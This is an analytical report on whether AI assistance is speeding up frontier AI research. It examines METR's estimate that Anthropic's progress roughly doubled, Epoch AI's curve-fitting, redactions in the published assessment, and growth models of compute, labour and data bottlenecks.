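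There is good reason to expect the term to be negative for a while, because developers can give a model millions of practice attempts at a task if a program can mark them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most with research that a program can mark, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. Agents might become excellent at improving benchmark scores but remain poor at finding methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments, or at developing qualities such as taste. Other practical fields could also lack the data that models need to surpass people.

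The progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against a strict limit of this kind. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on unfamiliar games, which are neither coding problems nor mathematics. With the provider adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. But the games are still easy to mark, and ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

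A strong narrow system might also remove the limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a system optimizing its benchmark scores discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. A model built on that algorithm could improve at legal work or laboratory science without millions of automatically marked attempts. Broad capability might therefore lag for several generations and then catch up quickly after one discovery, so even a clearly negative superelasticity today would be a poor predictor of how far gains will spread in a few years.

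## Whether capability growth has sped up and whether AI is the cause

Progress on benchmarks sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. AI's help with research is an unlikely cause, since METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The year since October 2025 is harder to judge, because by then AI was doing much of the work at the leading laboratories. Most of the evidence about that year comes from inside one company, Anthropic.

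### Testing straight lines against curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50 per cent time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, which represents a constant pace. The second used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the third was a line that could bend once, at the date that best fitted the data. The other five could steepen continuously. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date and so corresponds to an intelligence explosion.

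A flexible curve nearly always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so a close fit proves little. Suppose a score is 100, 110 and 122 in three successive years. A quadratic curve passes exactly through all three points and predicts 136 for the fourth. The best straight line misses each point slightly and predicts about 133. If the fourth score is 132, the straight line predicted it better, even though it fitted the earlier scores less well.

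Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and measured their prediction error on models from the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the fit and the test. It also checked whether the best-predicting curve changed when it left out individual models or chose the data differently. One version, for example, filled in the days between record-setting releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

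The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures, with WeirdML V2 again the exception. On those three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved faster than other models. But several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Two straight lines and a hyperbola can look almost the same over six months, but the choice between them matters a great deal for forecasts, because the lines imply a faster but constant pace and the hyperbola implies explosive growth.

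Epoch AI credits reasoning models because the change came when they did and because separating them from other models predicted later scores well. It concedes that the label covers several changes made within a few months. Developers let models use more compute to answer each question, trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning (in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score), and had them write out their reasoning. How much each of these contributed can't be determined from the scores.

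### Why a bend doesn't reveal its cause

Reinforcement learning alone could speed up progress temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January data, estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

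If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of a laboratory's training compute and grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows 3.5-fold, its share is about 3 per cent after one year, 8 per cent after two and 23 per cent after three. At that rate the share would exceed 100 per cent in the fifth year, so growth in reinforcement learning compute must slow before then. Until it does, capability could rise unusually fast without AI doing any research.

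A trend across companies can also bend upward when no single company has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. A chart of the best model from any company could bend in the same way if a faster-improving company took the lead.

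Attributing a speed-up to AI requires knowing how compute, staff, data and training methods changed over the same period. Laboratories publish little of this information.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

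*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in each area
- headcount, and which staff the company credited with which progress
- spending on AI agents over time, code counts and staff surveys
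- documents on research that AI had done on its own
- forecasts of how a future model would score.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

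The unreleased models are the most valuable part of this evidence, because the public record lags behind the models a laboratory has built. The Indian Express gives their code names. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also had scores for an unreleased model from 2022.

The main measurement is how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grow on the AECI, the company's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a comparison by METR, in which Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

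### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval covers chance variation in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure of about two, even when METR changed the statistical method or the set of benchmarks, or left out certain models. The low end therefore seems to come from a few unusual choices.

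When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Rodriguez describes this as a comparison with other companies' models instead of Anthropic's own past. If so, the industry's earlier pace must have been about 1.36 times Anthropic's (1.9 / 1.4). For example, if Anthropic's index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, the industry's earlier pace would have been 13.6 points a year.

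METR offers two explanations for this gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, perhaps because the company was behind and then caught up, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The rivals' scores would then have risen faster than their real abilities, making the industry's earlier pace too high a baseline, and 1.4 would understate the speed-up.

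Rodriguez says public data can partly answer the question. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used it to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Catching up would also end once Anthropic drew level with its rivals, so if Anthropic kept its new pace after that, the catch-up explanation would be much weaker.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the strongest objection that Rodriguez found. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord concludes from the same scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, but this is a coincidence. In the example above, if 5 of the 19 points came from one unusually large run, the remaining 14 are 1.4 times the old 10. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 4.5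 points per doubling of compute, so a 5-point jump would need a run a little more than twice as large as the trend predicted.

Later models are the best test of Ord's reading, because after a one-off jump the scores should return to the old slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating* argues that this reading was tenable given only the released models, but that the internal models rule it out. The evidence from Model 2 is mixed. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, though it did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers. Much of the AECI evidence against a one-off jump therefore has to come from Models 3 and 4.

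The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord differently, saying that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and are only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check METR's main reason as they can the argument from test scores.

METR's comparison period is also a problem, because it runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and so covers models from before and after the change that Epoch AI found. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. If, hypothetically, the company had improved by 8 points a year until then and by 20 a year ever since, the average over the comparison period would be about 13 points a year. The pace since October 2025 would then look 1.5 times as fast, although nothing had changed for 20 months. The one-off jump when reasoning models arrived would have raised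 the earlier average and so reduced this effect. Rodriguez also describes the line as steepening around October, which a change in February wouldn't explain. Still, some of the 1.9 could be the older acceleration counted again.

METR's own range, from 1.3 to 3, takes in most of these doubts.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR did not expect to find a clear acceleration. It explains in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that progress depends partly on larger training runs and that research has diminishing returns. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both.

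Anthropic used more training compute each year, but METR, which had the company's figures, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. This is probably the firmest part of the causal argument, since compute can be counted. It doesn't fully answer Ord's point, because one very large run can bring compute forward by some months without changing its growth over several years.

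Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have made progress faster. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez argues that such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This fits the growth models, in which a one-time boost to research fades as the laboratory uses up the easier ideas, and only an input that keeps growing, as AI use at Anthropic did all year, can sustain the pace.

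Rodriguez also points to the timing. The acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code alone for hours at a time. But METR thinks other causes mattered a lot during the same period, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems.

In the interviews, one researcher said the team found some promising directions only because people could hand Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Staff claimed twelvefold productivity gains in informal polls, though METR gives these claims very little weight.

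From all this, METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The estimate doesn't apply to the whole year.

Applied to the AECI figure, 80 per cent gives the following (this arithmetic and the table below are not METR's):

speed-up = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

AI's part = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

pace with AI's part alone = 1 + 0.72 ≈ 1.7

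| Overall pace, relative to before October 2025 | AI caused half of the speed-up | AI caused 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers, or Ord's reading) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (AECI estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Of these six cases, AI alone doubles the pace only in the last. (Even a true doubling would not amount to self-sustaining acceleration.)

Dividing a speed-up into shares also depends on a convention. Suppose AI doubles each researcher's output and the laboratory doubles its staff, so that total output rises from one unit to four. Without AI, output would have been two units, so AI seems to account for two of the three extra units. Without the hiring, output would also have been two units, so hiring seems to account for two of the three as well, and the shares add up to 133 per cent. It is less ambiguous to ask how fast the laboratory would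 move today without AI. The simple subtraction used above gives 1.9 − 0.72, or about 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be making today's research 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is a different quantity from 1.7 times the old pace.

### Whether researchers could have become fast enough

If AI caused most of a doubling, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

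Cotra's reasoning resembles Greenblatt's. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, which is the square of that range.

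She then allows for rising difficulty, which means AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. She thinks the required uplift may be about tenfold after several months, but says it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra finds it striking that this tenfold speed-up is close to the twelvefold gain staff reported. But her figure means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, while the polls probably include time saved on work nobody would have done without AI. If that inflates the reported gain, the true speed-up is well below what she calculates is necessary. In that case, the pace has less than doubled, AI caused less of the increase, or researchers' speed matters more than she assumes.

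Estimates from the spring are also hard to reconcile with AI having caused most of the extra progress over the whole year. METR doesn't claim that it did. Under Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift gives an overall pace about 1.4 times as fast as without AI, and Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55-fold gives about 1.2 times. Both spring estimates could still be right if AI became much more useful by October.

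Greenblatt had thought carefully about the problem and expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. He changed his mind in response to METR's findings, so his new view is not separate evidence for them.

### Bottlenecks and errors in both directions

METR looked for anything likely to stop progress within 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. Rodriguez adds that METR could not rule out a much faster pace within six months.

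METR is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

METR also lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong. The estimate may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the AECI's focus on tasks whose results are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

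The AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the world. Rodriguez's example is mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores hasn't sped up much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index can miss such a change if its hardest questions are much easier than the work that models can now do. So the usual worry that benchmark gains overstate real ones isn't enough reason to discount the 1.9.

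### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

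The redacted parts include most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure and the analysis of bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 figure, at least in outline, but must take the cause largely on trust.

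Access to all the evidence would not have settled the question either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. Members of METR's team still disagree, though most of those who worked on the project conclude that the pace has roughly doubled.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. His argument has some merit, since a detailed account of which uses of AI worked would help any competitor, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the material from a government. *AI R&D Is Accelerating* supports a proposal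 by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capability growth at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

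A threshold based on pace can catch an acceleration of research that a test of full automation would miss. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

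Rodriguez writes that by the time the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal, with security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. It also plans to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

The estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle whether the pace has crossed the threshold of two, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20 per cent above the average, the speed-up would be about 1.6. On the other hand, Anthropic's engineers already reported a 1.5-fold gain from AI in August 2025, so METR's baseline may include some help from AI and be too fast for this comparison.

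The policy is also ambiguous about AI's role. A contribution of about 1.7 falls short if AI has to double the pace by itself, but METR's conclusions are enough if the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. Cotra takes the second view and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's use of the word "expects" makes her position easier to defend, because the company could meet the condition by forecasting a doubling for its next models, even if it had not yet measured one.

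Anthropic's position changed within a few months. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Benzinga reports that it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further gains. Cotra writes that in early November the company said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing the company declares the threshold crossed, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. By her account, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

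### The August report and the system cards

METR also used its access to check the August statement of "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, so the statement was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the result was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

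Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Benzinga describes the August claim as comparing the speed of research with what it would be *without AI*, while the 1.97 compares the recent pace with an earlier one. In the calculation above, the same laboratory is at 1.6 by the first measure and 1.9 by the second. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled its speed, even as its progress approached twice the old rate.

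The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models contain further estimates.

| Source | Estimated pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private figures for that report, as run by METR | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

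The private figure of 1.97 came before the figures of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, so that sequence doesn't show that the speed-up is itself increasing. The Opus card gives a minimum, and METR's estimate is well above it. According to Infobae, METR said its figure differs from the one in the Haiku card because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference of 0.2 is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, and all the estimates in the table could describe the same underlying pace.

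McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands under its policy and what new safety and security measures it will take. The analysis would not be of much use to outsiders unless it gave the scores and dates of the unreleased models and reported separately how the current pace compares with the past and how it compares with working without AI.

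METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and a similar assessment of a competitor would help explain the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. A company that was already at the frontier in 2024 had little catching up to do. If its internal scores also began to rise about twice as fast once its researchers relied on AI, and its training compute grew no faster than before, Anthropic's slow start would no longer be a good explanation for the acceleration.

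## Where the bottleneck lies and how to see it move

METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders therefore need other ways to find the step or input that limits research. This bottleneck moves as AI speeds up particular kinds of work. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The project now takes 55 hours, 5 for coding and 50 for everything else, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. Coding's share of the time falls from 50 to about 9 per cent.

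If a step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Even instant coding would only double the speed of this project. Making coding twice as fast again would save 2.5 hours, while making the other work 10 per cent faster would save 4.5 hours, so the laboratory should now look for gains outside coding.

### How far plentiful work can replace scarce work

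The formula assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before. But when code takes little effort to write, a laboratory can use more of it to partly replace scarce judgement. For example, a team might build and test five versions of an idea instead of having its best researcher work out which one is most promising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a limit on how much this can help. Suppose AI can do a fraction α of research tasks, with unlimited AI labour for them, and people do the rest. Compared with research without AI, output can rise by at most a factor of

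1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, again measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. The formula holds for σ below 1. From 1 upwards there is no ceiling. Putting in some values gives:

| σ | Ceiling if AI can do half of the tasks | Ceiling if AI can do 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 10 times |
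| 0.5 | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 3,125 times |

So a laboratory where AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks might be close to its limit or far from it, and we can't tell which without an estimate of σ.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

People can move from tasks that AI has taken over to tasks it can't do, but moving them doesn't add compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore estimates σ between research labour and experiment compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

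Their method infers σ from how laboratories respond to prices. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that keeps its costs down should respond by using more compute per researcher, and the increase should be larger when σ is higher. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by 41 per cent when σ is 0.5 and quadruple when σ is 2.

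The laboratories did buy far more compute per employee, and Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour and compute replace each other easily. But larger models may need larger experiments, so in an alternative version Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

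The estimates differ because a unit of compute became cheaper, while the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages.

The table shows what different values of σ imply for a laboratory that adds labour but no compute, assuming labour and compute have equal weight at the start.

| σ | Research effort with twice the labour | With eight times the labour | With unlimited labour |
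|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.78 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 1.40 times | 2.65 times | About 273 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 2.83 times | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 3.86 times | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu also work out when fully automated research could run away on a fixed stock of chips. Let φ be the direct effect of existing algorithms on discovery, λ the effect of research effort on discovery, and γ the weight of compute in research effort. Explosive growth requires

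- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1.

With φ at 0.4, λ at 0.6 and γ at 0.5, the left-hand sides are 1, 0.7 and 0.4. These values of φ and λ give the return to research of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assume. When σ is below 1, runaway growth would need a direct effect so strong that a constant human staff could produce runaway growth without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

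Neither estimate is solid. Laboratories don't publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant throughout the data. They concede that the assumption could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong.

The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe such results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible. That threshold may matter less in practice, because the table shows nearly the same result for 0.89 and 1 until labour has grown enormously. For the next few years, the important question is whether σ is close to zero.

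### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Compute can also limit progress after a discovery, if a better algorithm helps only in a large training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found little sign of this in published results. It estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the improvements behind that number. They removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change of architecture described below, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements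 partly overlap. Even with published estimates for some improvements they did not test, the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct.

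This complicates the measurement of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, even though the algorithm has not changed. It remains twice as efficient as a simpler Transformer. Part of the algorithmic progress in growth models could therefore come from growth in compute, and that part would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

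Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research drops from 1 to 0.37. Even a fully automated laboratory would then be far below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

That is probably too pessimistic for a leading laboratory. If it froze its compute today, it would still be working at a very large scale, where it would get the full benefit of a new discovery as good as the Transformer. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a fixed target, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which also counts against a strict dependence on scale. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch to that architecture can't explain the fall. Better data and newer training methods, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, may explain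 much of it.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and better LSTM settings could reduce it. Still, the results are a good reason to measure efficiency at several scales.

### Why progress may come in spurts

Cunningham and colleagues derive their growth spurts from a bottleneck inside the training process, where two algorithms are both necessary and AI helps to improve only one of them. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two parts:

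1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves A₂, while A₁ stays fixed. Let e be the percentage gain in overall efficiency from a 1 per cent gain in A₂. Overall progress accelerates by itself only if

direct effect + (AI's effect × e) + (% change in e per 1% rise in A₂) > 1

As A₂ improves, it accounts for less of the total compute, so e falls. In the table, both parts start with equal costs, the direct effect is 0.4 and AI's effect is 2.4. (The numbers are invented.)

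| Efficiency of the part AI improves | Overall efficiency | e | Left-hand side (threshold: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.11 | −0.22 |

Overall progress accelerates at first but stops accelerating before the improved part has doubled in efficiency. At that doubling, the improved part is still accelerating, since 0.4 + 2.4 × 0.33 is about 1.2. A laboratory that tracked only this part would see a runaway process while its overall progress was already slowing.

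A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as efficient.

Other improvements could loosen a limit. If AI finds ways to run models with less compute, the same chips can support more AI researchers, who can then look for further savings. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra loop could push a laboratory over the threshold when the main one is too weak. They think it is weak at present, because the agents in METR's speedrun test gained less and less from additional spending.

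### Where laboratories spend their compute

Spending is some evidence of which inputs laboratories find most useful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their research compute costs when they went public. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations, chip speed and rental prices, and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

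| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough. Leaving out one family of models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent. The OpenAI figure also looks very different from the one in the press report that Whitfill and Wu used, in which training cost three times as much as research, possibly because the press report counted unreleased models as training.

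Heavy spending on experiments suggests that laboratories find them valuable. It doesn't show how much more laboratories could achieve by adding AI labour while running the same experiments, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

According to its stock market filing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, up from $1.20 billion. By that estimate, the share rose from about half to two thirds. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the money between final runs, experiments and its own use of Claude, so we can't tell from the filing which of them grew most.

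These figures are ambiguous in the same way as the estimates of σ. Research compute spending grew about fivefold in a year. If Anthropic's staff grew two- to threefold, in line with recent years, compute spending per employee roughly doubled, which looks like compute replacing labour. But Cunningham and colleagues put the long-run growth of the largest training runs at four- to fivefold a year. If Anthropic's runs grew that fast, it could run few additional full-size experiments, and more researchers had to share them.

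OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so its spending is known mainly from estimates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025. Over the same period, the final training run for OpenAI's flagship model shrank, with GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to market pressure, because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time. A fall in the share of compute used for final runs can therefore result from deadlines as well as a shortage of chips.

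### Limits on chips, money and power

Chips are scarce across the industry. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies couldn't meet demand, even though they planned to invest nearly $700 billion this year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that demand still exceeded supply in November. Anthropic's filing describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than the company can supply. Because Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of chips, every experiment also costs it sales.

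Among chip components, the bottleneck may have moved towards memory. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 per cent of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent in its May 2026 analysis. Scarcity could explain the rise, but so could designs that use more memory per chip. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. The laboratories will get only part of that memory, but even 1 per cent would support hundreds of thousands of agents. Research would therefore probably run short of experiments or good judgement before it ran short of AI labour.

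Money is not an immediate obstacle for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Financing is tighter for its suppliers. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Building sites and power could also become limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth may also run out. Laboratories have lengthened their runs by about 1.4-fold a year and could reach nine months around 2027, and Epoch AI expects runs longer than about that not to be worthwhile. Laboratories would then need to add chips faster to keep training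 compute growing at the same pace.

### Signs that the limit has moved

If coding stops being the limit, compute, judgement or data could take its place. Each would leave different traces in a laboratory's records:

| Signal | Coding is the limit | Compute is the limit | Judgement is the limit | Data are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of spending | Engineers and coding agents take a growing share | Chips for experiments take a growing share | Senior researchers take a growing share | Expert-written data and practice tasks take a growing share |
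| Waiting times | Chips stand idle until the code is ready | Finished code waits for chips | Code and results wait for people to review them or choose the next step | Training runs wait for suitable tasks or reliable marking |
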